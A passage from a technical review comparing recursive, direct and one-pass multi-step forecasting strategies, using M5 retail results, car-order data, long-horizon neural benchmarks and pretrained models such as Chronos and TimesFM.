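*Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) attributes the winning method's accuracy and robustness to the two kinds of forecast complementing each other. Ma and Fildes reran the winner's code and reported the error of each part.

| Model | Days 1,830–1,857 | 1,858–1,885 | 1,886–1,913 | 1,914–1,941 | Final test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
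| Recursive, by store | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.474 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| Recursive, by store and category | 0.580 | 0.647 | 0.612 | 0.513 | 0.579 | 0.586 |
| Recursive, by store and department | 0.577 | 0.626 | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.548 | 0.577 |
| Non-recursive, by store | 0.739 | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.773 | 0.525 | 0.664 |
| Non-recursive, by store and category | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.593 | 0.757 | 0.547 | 0.695 |
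| Non-recursive, by store and department | 0.824 | 0.779 | 0.623 | 0.852 | 0.599 | 0.735 |
| Average of all six | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |

(Scores over all 12 levels.)

The average beat all six models in two windows, including the final test, and beat the three non-recursive models in every window. But over all five windows, the recursive models by store and department alone were slightly better than the average, at 0.577 against 0.584.

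In's own validation had shown recursion to be more accurate on average but less stable, which is why he combined the two. Recursion was also more accurate on average in these results, but the non-recursive models varied more from window to window.

Let two forecasts have root mean squared errors σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₁ is the smaller, and let ρ be the average product of their errors divided by σ₁σ₂. Then

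MSE of the average = ¼(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂),

which is below σ₁² if ρ < (3σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2σ₁σ₂).

If the errors are 10 and 12 units, the average is more accurate than the better forecast when ρ is below 0.65. Its error is 9.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 10.7 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = −0.5, when the two forecasts usually miss in opposite directions, its error is 5.6. Hendry and Clements (2002) point out that combining can clearly help when one forecast is biased upwards and the other downwards, but they doubt that forecasters would build systematically biased models.

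This formula explains the M5 pattern. At the product-store level, the errors consist mostly of daily randomness that no model can predict, so all six models make nearly the same errors. The scores imply a ρ of about 0.98, and in the final test the average only matched the best single model, at 0.866. For total sales, the randomness of individual products largely cancels out, so the models' own errors matter more. If the three models of each kind made the same errors, the scores for total sales would imply a ρ of about −0.3 in the final test and −0.4 in the window for days 1,886 to 1,913, the two windows in which averaging beat every component. In the window between them, ρ was about 0.8, and the average scored 0.540, compared with 0.214 for the best recursive model.

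### Zeros and drift

Sales with many zeros can bias a recursive forecast. Suppose a product sells at most one unit a day. The chance of a sale is 0.5 on the day after a sale and 0.2 on the day after none, so in the long run it sells on 29% of days. A decision tree can learn these two probabilities by splitting on whether yesterday's sales were above 0.5. But the recursive forecast feeds back 0.2 or 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. Neither is above 0.5, so from the second day on the forecast is always 0.2, which is 30% too low. Drawing simulated sales of 0 or 1 and averaging many paths, as described earlier for nonlinear series, would avoid this bias.

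Average sales over recent days are a safer input, because an average can be fractional in training too. But averages can let small errors build up. If a model's forecast is always 1% above the average of the previous seven values, feeding it back for 28 days makes the last forecast about 8% too high. A non-recursive model with the same 1% error would be only 1% too high on day 28.

Errors like these barely affect a single product's score, but they add up at higher levels if many products share them. Ma and Fildes split the error of a total into the products' own error variances and the covariances between them. With 30,490 products and equal error variances, an average correlation of only 0.001 makes the variance of the total's error about 31 times as large as it would be with independent errors. The training criterion does not include these covariances. Ma and Fildes found that the correlations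 changed from window to window, and they attributed the unstable totals to this.

Two of the top five entries used methods that would limit drift. The fifth-placed entry rescaled its recursive forecasts so that average sales in each store and department matched those of the previous 28 days. The third-placed entry trained its recurrent networks on sampled predictions instead of actual values, so the training inputs were more like those the networks receive when forecasting. We can't tell from either entry how much its correction helped. Non-recursive forecasts of total sales had equally erratic errors, so feedback cannot be the only cause. When overall sales shift, a model whose latest sales input is four weeks old will miss the change.

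Ma and Fildes got steadier totals by forecasting at the store-department level, where there are only 70 series and few zeros. They forecast these series with one pooled non-recursive model, then divided each forecast among the products according to recent sales. This method averaged 0.563 over the five windows, better than the winner's average of six models, although it was less accurate than recursion at the product-store level.

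### Monthly car orders

*Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) extended the M5 winner's method to a German premium carmaker. The data contain about 190,000 monthly order counts for 4,386 combinations of market and car type. Each series averages about 43 months, far shorter than the series in M5. The researchers forecast six months ahead and tested on seven overlapping windows in the last year of data.

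They used the usual direct strategy, with a separate LightGBM model for each month ahead, and compared it with recursion, DirRec and an average of all three. For the car types they added the M5 winner's method, which averages direct and recursive forecasts over several pools. One version pooled by market and product group. In the other, they chose the pools by an optimisation based on validation errors, which led to pooling by body type, by market and by groups of similar markets.

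| Level | Series | Best simple method | Direct | Recursive | DirRec | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brand | 1 | 0.640 | 1.145 | 0.750 | 1.267 | 1.020 |
| Market | 23 | 0.648 | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.579 |
| Market and product cluster | 115 | 0.608 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.804 | 0.546 |
| Market and product line | 412 | 0.579 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.675 | 0.436 |
| Market and car type | 4,386 | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.478 | 0.516 |

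(RMSSE. The simple methods include ARIMA, exponential smoothing and repeating the last value.)

The whole brand has only one series, with at most 11 years of monthly training data. On that series, the direct strategy's MSE was 2.3 times that of recursion, and repeating the last value beat both. At levels with at least 23 series to pool, direct and recursive forecasts differed by 5% or less. This fits the argument that pooling removes much of recursion's variance advantage, though the levels also differ in how noisy they are.

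At the car-type level, the winner's method scored 0.469 with fixed pools and 0.418, the best result, with the chosen pools. Nahrendorf and colleagues did not report a score for the average of direct and recursive forecasts from a single pool, so the gain could come from averaging the two strategies, averaging across pools or choosing better pools.

The ranking also depends on the error measure. The version with the chosen pools had a total absolute error of 69.5% of total orders, compared with 65.4% for the version with fixed pools. The version with the chosen pools also had a bias of 0.50, which by the study's definition means its forecasts were too low.

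Biases cancel most clearly in the average of the three forecasts. For car types, the direct and recursive forecasts were both too high, with biases of −0.19 and −0.18, while DirRec had a bias of 0.47. The average of all three had a bias of 0.03 because DirRec's bias offset the other two. Averaging only the direct and recursive forecasts would have left the bias almost unchanged.

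## Long-horizon benchmarks for neural networks

The M5 entrants forecast 28 days ahead. Researchers who design neural networks for forecasting have mostly used longer horizons, usually 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and the same few public data sets.

| Data | Series | Observations per series | Interval | Separate 720-step periods in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2: load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 7 each | 17,420 | 1 hour | 4.8 |
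| ETTm1, ETTm2: the same transformers | 7 each | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 19 |
| Electricity: use by 321 customers | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 7.3 |
| Traffic: occupancy of San Francisco freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 4.9 |
| Weather: 21 indicators, Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | 15 |
| Exchange: currency rates | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | 2.1 |
| ILI: US patients with flu-like illness | 7 | 966 | 1 week | 3.2 (of 60 weeks) |

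Researchers usually train on the first 60% or 70% of each series and test on the last 20%. They standardise the values first, so an MSE of 1 is roughly the error of always forecasting the average. They forecast from every possible starting point in the test data, which gives hundreds or thousands of heavily overlapping forecasts. The exchange-rate test data contain only about two separate 720-day periods, so a ranking of models at that horizon depends on those two periods.

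### The switch to one pass

Early neural forecasters often worked recursively. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Informer* that the error of one such network, an LSTM, rose steeply beyond 48 steps on hourly electrical transformer temperatures. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also produces its output one value at a time, so a 720-step forecast takes 720 runs. Informer is a Transformer that uses the multi-output strategy, forecasting every step in a single run. Its decoder receives known values followed by zeros as placeholders for the future, along with the time stamps, and fills in all the placeholders together.

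Zhou and colleagues also ran the same network with step-by-step output on ETTh1. At 336 steps the two versions were about equally accurate, with an MSE of 0.207 for one pass and 0.201 for step by step. At 480 steps the MSE was 0.198 for one pass and 0.392 for step by step. The one-pass network did slightly better at 480 steps than at 336, although the longer forecast should be harder. Differences of a few percent therefore mean little here, but the nearly twofold gap between the two versions at 480 steps is harder to dismiss.

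Their main results on recursion were mixed. On electricity use, DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts one step at a time, beat Informer up to 336 hours ahead (an error of 0.414 against Informer's 0.489 at 336 hours) but lost at 720 hours (0.563 against 0.540). Nevertheless, almost all later Transformers forecast the whole horizon in one pass.

### A linear map against the Transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, noted that the non-Transformer methods in these comparisons were all recursive. They suspected that much of the Transformers' reported gain came from the one-pass strategy rather than the architecture. To test this, they built the simplest one-pass model they could, in which each future value is a weighted sum of past values. One variant (DLinear) splits the inputs into a trend and a remainder, and another (NLinear)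 subtracts the last value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast. All series in a data set share the same weights.

The table compares the best of the three linear models with FEDformer, the best Transformer in these comparisons, and with repeating the last value.

| Data | Linear, 96 steps | FEDformer, 96 steps | Last value, 96 steps | Linear, 720 steps | FEDformer, 720 steps | Last value, 720 steps |
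|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 1.647 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 | 0.464 | 0.626 | 2.811 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.403 | 0.465 |
| ETTh1 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 | 0.440 | 0.506 | 1.339 |
| ETTm1 | 0.299 | 0.379 | 1.214 | 0.425 | 0.543 | 1.319 |
| Exchange | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 0.823 |

(MSE.)

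The linear models took 336 past values as input and the Transformers took 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because longer inputs improved the linear models but not the Transformers. With 96 inputs, the plain linear model had an MSE on ETTh1 of 0.400 for 96-step forecasts and 0.515 for 720-step forecasts, slightly worse than FEDformer. On exchange rates, its error was still much lower than FEDformer's.

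They also simplified Informer in stages. Its 96-step MSE on ETTh1 was 0.865 for the full model, 0.613 with linear layers in place of attention, 0.454 with most of the other parts also removed, and 0.400 with only a single linear layer left.

These results show that the Transformers' architecture added little or nothing on these data. They do not measure how much the switch from iterated to one-pass forecasting added, because every model in the experiments produced all its steps in one pass. That would have required testing an iterated version of the linear model too. The claim that the switch explains most of the gain therefore remained a hypothesis, though later papers often repeat it, including *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023).

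That paper attributes the success of linear maps to periodicity and finds that they struggle with aperiodic signals. If an hourly series repeats every day, a linear map can forecast any step by copying the value from the same hour of an earlier day. With 336 inputs it can average 14 earlier days, which removes most of the noise. A one-step model with the same lags could also learn to copy those hours and then forecast recursively, so periodicity alone does not favour forecasting all steps in one pass.

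In another test, Zeng and colleagues moved the 96-step input window back by 96 steps and forecast the same 720 future values. FEDformer's MSE rose by only 6% on Electricity and 2% on Traffic, which suggests that the latest values matter little on such data.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether Transformers did poorly for lack of data. On Traffic, they trained FEDformer and Autoformer, another Transformer, on either the full 12,281 training hours or a single year of 8,760. The shorter sample gave a lower error in seven of eight comparisons, and they concluded that the amount of data was not the limiting factor. But the shorter sample still had 8,760 hours for each of 862 sensors, and they did not repeat the test with the linear models. The test therefore does not show how either kind of model would perform on series of 50 or 400 observations.

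### Why long series can support so many coefficients

A linear map from p lags to H steps has (p + 1)H coefficients, counting intercepts. With 336 lags, a map to 720 steps has 242,640 coefficients, while a one-step linear model has 337. DLinear has two such maps, so with 96 lags and 720 steps it has 139,680 coefficients. Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer have 14 to 21 million parameters.

The large total number of coefficients is misleading, because a least-squares map is equivalent to a separate regression for each step, each with only p + 1 coefficients. The table compares p + 1 with the number of training rows available.

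| Training data | Lags | Steps | Rows per series | Coefficients per step | Rows per coefficient, one series | Rows per coefficient, all series pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 12,280 hours | 336 | 720 | 11,225 | 337 | 33 | 28,712 |
| ETTh1, 10,452 hours | 336 | 720 | 9,397 | 337 | 28 | 195 |
| ILI, 676 weeks | 60 | 60 | 557 | 61 | 9 | 64 |
| One series, 50 months | 24 | 24 | 3 | 25 | 0.1 | – |

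Estimating 337 coefficients from 9,397 rows adds about 4% to the noise variance, by the rough formula for estimation variance. The true figure is higher because neighbouring rows share nearly all their shocks and the pooled series also move together. Still, the direct strategy's main disadvantage is small on these data sets. With 50 months of data, there would be fewer rows than coefficients for the same kind of map, so least squares would have no unique solution.

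### Training on short blocks and iterating them

Recursion returned to these benchmarks in a new form in 2026, when Ma, Mu and colleagues trained ordinary multi-output networks on short blocks and then iterated them. *To See Far, Look Close* calls this procedure Evolutionary Forecasting. Suppose a network takes 720 past values and forecasts the next 96. To forecast 720 steps, it drops the oldest 96 inputs after each run, appends its own forecasts and runs again. This takes eight runs, with only the first half of the last run's forecasts needed. In the eighth run, 672 of the 720 inputs are forecasts and 48 are observations.

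This procedure uses the same model for every block, unlike the block strategy. It is the recursive strategy when the block is one step long and the multi-output strategy when the block is as long as the horizon.

Ma and colleagues tested eight architectures on the common data sets, using every combination of input, block and forecast lengths of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The next table gives the MSE of six of these architectures for 720-step forecasts from 720 inputs.

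| Model | ETTh1, one pass | ETTh1, 96-step blocks | Weather, one pass | Weather, 96-step blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.488 | 0.481 | 0.316 | 0.317 |
| SparseTSF | 0.489 | 0.479 | 0.321 | 0.325 |
| TimeEmb | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.317 | 0.321 |
| TimeMixer | 0.548 | 0.489 | 0.313 | 0.334 |
| PatchTST | 0.521 | 0.455 | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| iTransformer | 0.553 | 0.476 | 0.352 | 0.382 |

On ETTh1, iterating 96-step blocks beat forecasting the whole horizon in one pass for all eight architectures, by 8% on average. On Weather, it did worse for all six architectures in the table. A 96-step block covers four days on ETTh1 but 16 hours on Weather, which is less than one daily cycle. Blocks of 192 steps did better than one pass on Weather for PatchTST (0.331) and iTransformer (0.343), so the best block length depends on the data.

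Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim, that one iterated model beats a set of models trained separately for each horizon. Their main evidence is a count of wins, which is biased towards iteration in several ways. For each horizon they compared four block lengths, only one of which matches the horizon, so an unmatched length would come first 75% of the time even if block length made no difference. In their ETTh1 and Weather results with 720 inputs, the matched length was best in 23% and 30% of cases, about what chance would give. When they compared a single iterated model with the separate models, they chose its input and block lengths from the reported errors and counted ties as wins. At the horizon equal to its block length, the iterated model is identical to the separate model if both use the same inputs, so that horizon is always a tie and counts as a win.

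The consistent results for fixed 96-step blocks on ETTh1 are better evidence, but DLinear shows that the training procedure can affect even these. DLinear fits separate coefficients for each forecast step, so training it on 96 or 720 outputs should give nearly the same forecasts for the first 96 steps. The reported MSEs for those steps were 0.404, 0.369, 0.380 and 0.411 for the four output lengths, a spread of 11%. Differences in training rows are too small to explain this spread, which leaves the details of gradient training and early stopping.

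### Why training on long outputs can hurt

Many networks trained to forecast 720 steps are less accurate over the first 96 than the same networks trained to forecast only 96. On ETTh1, PatchTST's MSE over the first 96 steps was 0.479 when trained on 720 steps and 0.405 when trained on 96, and iTransformer's was 0.473 and 0.392. Ben Taieb and Atiya had found the same early-step bias in simulations with small networks and attributed it to the weight of later steps in the training criterion.

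Ma and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, the directions in which each part of the error would move the network's parameters. They split the 720 steps into four segments, computed a gradient for each, and measured the cosine between pairs. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Gradients for near and distant segments were often nearly at right angles, and sometimes opposed. More distant segments had a higher cosine with the total gradient, and for iTransformer on Weather the cosine was only about 0.2 for the near steps. They concluded that the distant steps "hijack" training.

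The unequal segment sizes explain part of this pattern. The segments contain 96, 96, 144 and 384 steps, so the first makes up 13% of the steps and the last 53%. If the four gradients had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, their cosines with the total gradient would be 0.22, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.89. DLinear shows the same rise, although its steps share no parameters and cannot conflict. The cosines therefore confirm that the distant steps have more weight, but they do not show that this weight does harm. The poor early forecasts of the networks with shared layers are better evidence of harm.

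A second explanation is that longer outputs leave fewer training rows. At 720 steps this hardly matters on ETTh1, where one-pass training has 9,013 rows and training on 96-step blocks has 9,637. It matters more when the horizon is a large fraction of the series. Ma and colleagues extended the horizon for PatchTST and iTransformer until the evaluation data held only one forecast window. On ETTh1, iteration beat one pass at every block length, and the gap widened with the horizon. On Weather, 96-step blocks eventually failed, but longer blocks did not. Results at the longest horizons rest on one or very few forecasts, but they point in the same direction as the earlier cases, in which a high ratio of horizon to series length hurt the direct strategy.

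Iterated forecasts need long inputs to come close to the accuracy of a single pass. When DLinear forecast 720 steps of the Weather dataset, iterating in 96-step blocks gave an MSE 10% higher than a single pass when both used 96 input steps, 8% higher with 192 and 0.3% higher with 720. This is similar to the noisy AR(1), where extra lags closed the gap between the recursive and direct strategies, and it fits McElroy's result that the two coincide when linear models use the whole past. Ma and colleagues explain the DLinear result by the number of runs whose inputs are all forecasts.

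### One set of curves for all the steps

*Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, whose authors include Ben Taieb, replaces the list of outputs with a function of the step:

forecast for step h = θ₀ + θ₁·φ₁(h) + … + θ₁₆·φ₁₆(h).

The network computes the 17 numbers θ from the series' past. It also learns the 16 curves φ, which are the same for every series. A forecaster can request a forecast for any step, including steps between or beyond those used in training.

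At whole steps, this is a multi-output model whose forecast paths must all be mixtures of the same few curves. If the θs were linear in 336 lags, a 720-step forecast would need about 17,000 coefficients, compared with 243,000 for an ordinary linear map, which lacks this low-rank sharing between steps.

The researchers prove that their strategy has lower estimation variance than the multi-output strategy, which in turn has lower variance than the direct one. The proof assumes that the errors at all steps carry information about the same parameters, so it does not cover an unrestricted linear map, where multi-output and direct forecasts are identical. In the proof, their strategy's advantage over multi-output also comes from training at fractional steps. In their experiments on real data they trained only on whole steps, so any gain there is more likely to come from the restriction to a few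 curves.

Those experiments are unusually well controlled. The researchers fitted each of four types of network (LSTM, convolutional, Transformer and a state-space model called S4) to 16 pooled data sets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions, and changed only how the network produced its forecasts. They kept the parameter counts of the pooled models within about 3% of each other and averaged the results over five runs.

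The continuous strategy had a lower error than multi-output in 40 of 64 comparisons, by 2.6% on average. The difference exceeded two standard errors in 20 comparisons, 12 favouring the continuous strategy and 8 favouring multi-output. The continuous strategy's advantage was greatest on hourly data with a 48-step horizon, where it cut the error by 49% with a Transformer. The two were about equal on yearly data with a six-step horizon, and multi-output was better on daily data with all four networks. The continuous strategy had a lower error than the recursive strategy in 58 of 64 comparisons, by 19% on average.

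### Short and noisy series

Most neural benchmarks fix the output strategy and vary the architecture. Green and colleagues compared strategies on ETTm1, but only for forecasts two steps ahead. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* reports 918 training runs that forecast hourly currency, cryptocurrency and share-index prices 4 and 24 hours ahead. All nine architectures forecast every step in one pass, partly to keep accumulated error from affecting the comparison, so the results cannot show whether recursion would have done worse.

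The forecasts got the direction of price changes right 50.08% of the time, no better than chance. Random seeds explained at most 0.04% of the variation in error, but every seed used the same training data, so this figure doesn't measure estimation variance. The choice of strategy might matter most on series like these, since one-pass models can fit chance patterns separately at every step.

The exchange rates in the standard benchmarks offer weak evidence of this. Published rates contain little measurement noise, and the latest value is hard to beat as a forecast. Zeng and colleagues found that repeating it was as accurate as the best linear model at a 96-day horizon, and they suggested that the Transformers had overfitted sudden changes in the training data. Ma and colleagues reported that DLinear with 96 inputs had a 720-day MSE of 0.749 in one pass and 0.554 when iterated in 96-day blocks.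 The AR(1) formulas also predict a lower error for iteration under innovation noise, but the test period has room for only two 720-day forecasts, which is too few to establish the size of the gap.

Recursive forecasting was the least accurate method in Continuous Horizon's simulations with measurement noise. The paper simulated five kinds of process with variance 1, added noise with variance 0.25, and forecast 12 steps from 16 past values.

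| Process | Continuous | Multi-output | Direct | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting | 0.873 | 0.934 | 0.915 | 0.939 |
| Aperiodic | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.763 |
| Periodic | 0.568 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Slowly changing cycle | 0.623 | 0.640 | 0.639 | 0.671 |
| Faster-changing cycle | 0.689 | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.743 |

(Root mean squared error.)

The recursive strategy's error was 1% to 6% higher than the direct strategy's. The researchers also repeated Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations with increasing noise. At the highest noise level, the continuous strategy had the lowest total error on the two nonlinear processes, but recursion had a lower error than it on the linear one. They call this observation noise, but the processes they define contain only innovation noise. In the linear process, larger innovations only rescale the series, so recursion's lower error there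 looks like the familiar advantage of iterating a one-step model on a linear process.

Many of the competition series are far shorter than those in the long-horizon benchmarks. The shortest series have 11 to 20 observations in the yearly data sets and 18 to 30 in the quarterly ones. With a Transformer, the recursive strategy beat multi-output on seven of the eight yearly and quarterly data sets, though two of the margins were below 0.2%. With the other three networks, it rarely did. Pooling the series gives every strategy plenty of training rows, so short series are a problem mainly because they limit how many past observations the network can use as inputs.

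The comparison also included exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which iterate a one-step model fitted to each series alone. On the 617 monthly M1 series, which have 48 to 150 observations, both beat all 16 combinations of network and strategy. Exponential smoothing had an error of 0.73 relative to repeating the last value, and the best network had 0.81. On monthly tourism data, where about half the series are erratic or intermittent, exponential smoothing had 0.45 and the best network 0.59. On the much larger M4 monthly set, the LSTM with the continuous strategy did better, with 0.71 against 0.88 for exponential smoothing.

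## Pretrained forecasting models

The networks in the previous section were trained on the same data sets they later forecast. A pretrained model is instead trained once on a very large collection of series, and can then forecast a new series from its past values without further fitting. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) trained such models on 28 data sets with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations, plus synthetic series. On 27 data sets not used in their training, the models were about as accurate as the best networks trained on each data set.

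### What a short series still limits

Fifty observations are too few to estimate many coefficients. A pretrained model estimates none from them and uses them only as context, the past values from which it forecasts. The length of the series still limits how much the model can infer about the process.

Suppose half the pretraining series are AR(1)s with φ = 0.9 and half have φ = 0.7, all with normal shocks of the same variance. A well-trained model weights the two values by how well each fits the context. If the true value is 0.7, the typical odds favouring it are only about 1.5 to 1 after 10 observations and 7 to 1 after 50. If it is 0.9, they are about 3 to 1 after 10 and 190 to 1 after 50. With a short context, the forecast is therefore a compromise between the two processes.

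Pretraining also weakens the case for recursion on short series. In the AR(1) calculations, recursion was more precise because separate direct regressions don't use the relationship between steps. A pretrained model that forecasts step 12 directly can learn this relationship from other series, so it can estimate the one-step persistence from the context and raise it to the twelfth power. If the pretraining data contain enough similar series, recursion's variance advantage should mostly disappear, as it does with pooling.

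### One value at a time or all at once

Chronos adapts a language model to numbers. It divides the series by the average absolute value of its context and rounds each result to one of about 4,000 levels, which it uses in place of words. The model predicts the probability of each level for the next value. It forecasts recursively, drawing a level at random from these probabilities, appending it to the context and repeating. Ansari, Stella and colleagues simulated 20 such paths for each series and used the median at each step as the point forecast.

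*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google's TimesFM, which forecasts recursively in blocks. The model reads the series in patches of 32 values, forecasts the next 128 values at once, and feeds them back as input to forecast further ahead. A 256-step forecast takes two runs, where 32-step outputs would take eight.

Amazon's later models don't feed their forecasts back in as inputs within their maximum output length. Chronos-Bolt directly predicts quantiles for many steps. (The actual value should fall below the 0.9 quantile 90% of the time.) Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) reads the context followed by placeholders for the future, then fills in all the placeholders in one pass, with 21 quantiles for each step. Its developers varied the number of future patches at random during training, so one model can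 serve many horizons. *LightGTS* (2025) lists inflexible horizons as the main drawback of models with a fixed set of outputs.

Google has since moved to forecasting in a single forward pass as well, according to Google Research's August 2026 announcement, *TimesFM-3*. In September, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) ranked TimesFM-3 first on two public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. IBM's PatchTST-FM came second on GIFT-Eval and Chronos-2 second on fev-bench, and both also forecast in one pass. In October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reported first place on both benchmarks for a new model with 209 million parameters. These models differ in size, training data and architecture, so their ranking is not evidence about output methods.

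### What sampled paths add

Feeding sampled values back into the model avoids the bias that comes from feeding back point forecasts when the process is nonlinear. It also shows how errors at different steps are related, which separate quantiles for each step cannot show.

If each week's sales are 0.8 times the previous week's plus a normal shock with variance 1, the forecast of the four-week total has a standard deviation of 4.35. A forecaster who has only the separate weekly distributions would get 2.65 by treating the weeks as independent, or the equivalent of 5.23 by adding up the weekly quantiles, which assumes the weekly errors are perfectly correlated. Sampled paths give the right answer because each path contains one possible set of four weekly values, which can be added up.

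Feeding back a point forecast loses this information and makes the later quantiles too narrow. In the same process, a model that is fed its own step-1 median as an observation gives an error variance of 1 at step 2, when the true variance is 1.64. At long horizons the true variance approaches 2.78, so the model's intervals are about 60% as wide as they should be.

Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, the median of 20 sampled paths is a noisy estimate of the true median. With normal errors, this raises the mean absolute error by nearly 4%. Using 500 paths would reduce the increase to under 0.2%, but requires generating 25 times as many paths.

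### One frozen model, run in different ways

Kim, Lee and Song (2026) ran the most controlled test, in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*. They kept the parameters of Chronos-2 fixed and changed only how it forecast the horizon. Chronos-2 works in patches of 16 steps. They compared forecasting the whole horizon in one pass with forecasting it in blocks of one, two or four patches, feeding each block back in as input for the next.

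The evaluation used the 100 tasks of fev-bench and measured error by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the average absolute error divided by the typical size of past seasonal changes. The table shows how much higher the error was than with one pass, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Steps per run | All 100 tasks | 19 tasks with horizons above 128 steps | Tasks won and lost against one pass, horizons above 128 |
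|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1% (2.0 to 4.4) | 10.7% (6.3 to 16.0) | 0 won, 19 lost |
| 32 | 1.2% (0.6 to 1.9) | 4.8% (2.2 to 7.7) | 4 won, 15 lost |
| 64 | 0.2% (−0.1 to 0.5) | 0.6% (−0.8 to 2.3) | 9 won, 10 lost |

The first column understates the effect because in 34 of the tasks the horizon fits in one patch, so all the methods give the same forecast. On the other 66, feeding back one patch at a time raised the error by about 4.7%.

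This is compatible with the success of iterated 96-step blocks on ETTh1, because Ma and colleagues trained a separate network for each block length and short blocks improved the early steps. Kim and colleagues used the same parameters throughout, so shorter blocks added feedback without improving the early steps.

Kim and colleagues' test is still somewhat unfair to recursion. Chronos-2 learned to forecast from observed values rather than its own forecasts, and its developers designed it to forecast in one pass. Kim and colleagues also fed back point forecasts rather than sampled paths, and limited their claims to point accuracy.

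Iteration did help on some individual forecasts. In the search by Kim and colleagues, choosing the best sequence of block lengths for each forecast in hindsight cut the error by 3.3% over all tasks and 9.1% on the longest horizons. Much of this gain is luck, since the best of many noisy forecasts always looks good afterwards. When they trained a small network to choose the sequence in advance, the error fell by only 0.20% and 0.68%, and the median computing time on the longest horizons rose from 0.25 to 18 seconds. With a second model, Moirai, the gains were 0.23% and 0.28%.

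Averaging the forecasts from one pass and the three block lengths was 0.8% worse on the 66 tasks than using one pass alone. In the M5 competition, averaging recursive and non-recursive forecasts helped with total sales because their errors differed. Forecasts from one set of parameters probably have similar errors, so averaging cancels less of them.

### Training a model for each output method

Das and colleagues had earlier trained versions of TimesFM with output blocks from 8 to 128 steps and used each to forecast 512 steps on the four ETT data sets. The average error fell steadily as the blocks grew. A 512-step forecast takes 64 runs with the shortest blocks and 4 with the longest. Training a version for each block length avoids the unfairness of iterating a model designed for one pass, but it also changes the training target. The gain could therefore come from feeding fewer forecasts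 back into the model or from learning to forecast further ahead.

In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) compared a one-pass model with one that forecasts a patch at a time, feeding each patch back as input. Both models had about 255 million parameters and were trained on the same mixture of data for 100,000 steps. They varied the patch size and tested every version on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval.

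| | One pass | Patch by patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch sizes compared (context of 2,048) | 8 to 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Best patch size overall | 8 | 64 |
| Short horizons (55 tasks), most wins by MASE | 8 | 16 |
| Medium and long horizons (42 tasks), most wins by MASE | 8 | 128 |

The one-pass model with 8-step patches was the most accurate. The best patch-by-patch model needed about an eighth as much computation to train. It also produced forecasts faster on a laptop processor, so recursion is not always slower.

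Patch size affected the two models differently, which suggests that feeding forecasts back into a model does some harm. In the one-pass model, larger patches only make the input coarser, and accuracy fell at every horizon. In the patch-by-patch model, larger patches also mean that the model uses its own forecasts as input fewer times, and the best patch size grew with the horizon. If feedback did no harm, small patches should have been best there too.

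Yehya and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in how they scale the data, encode positions and produce quantiles. The patch-by-patch model's results for small patches are less certain because they come from one training run for 16-step patches and two for 32-step patches. This model also uses its median forecast as input for later steps, so its later quantiles are probably too narrow. That could partly explain why it does better with large patches when the score covers the whole predicted distribution, but its point forecasts are also better with large patches.

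### New versions that changed several things

Comparing Chronos with Chronos-Bolt looks like a test of recursive against single-pass forecasting. According to the model card for Amazon's *Chronos-Bolt (Mini)*, Chronos-Bolt models are up to 250 times faster than the original Chronos models of the same size, and more accurate across 27 data sets. The Base version was more accurate than the original Large model and over 600 times faster.

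This comparison does not isolate the effect of the strategy, because Chronos-Bolt also reads patches instead of single values. Its developers trained it on quantile loss, which they also used to evaluate its probabilistic forecasts, and it avoids the noise of estimating quantiles from 20 samples. In the GitHub discussion *Why does Chronos-Bolt achieve significantly better results and performance compared to Chronos-T5*, one reply lists these differences and says it is hard to tell which matters most. By the calculation above, sampling noise alone could account for a few percent of the error.

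Comparisons between models from different developers mix even more factors. On fev-bench, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues reported that Chronos-2 had a quantile error 47.3% below that of a seasonal naive forecast and a median running time of 3.6 seconds. For Toto-1.0, which forecasts recursively, patch by patch, the error was 40.7% below and the time was 90.7 seconds. For ARIMA, also a recursive method, the figures were 20.6% and 187 seconds. Chronos-2 can also use outside predictors such as promotions, which many fev-bench tasks include and the other two models do not use.

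### Context length and noise

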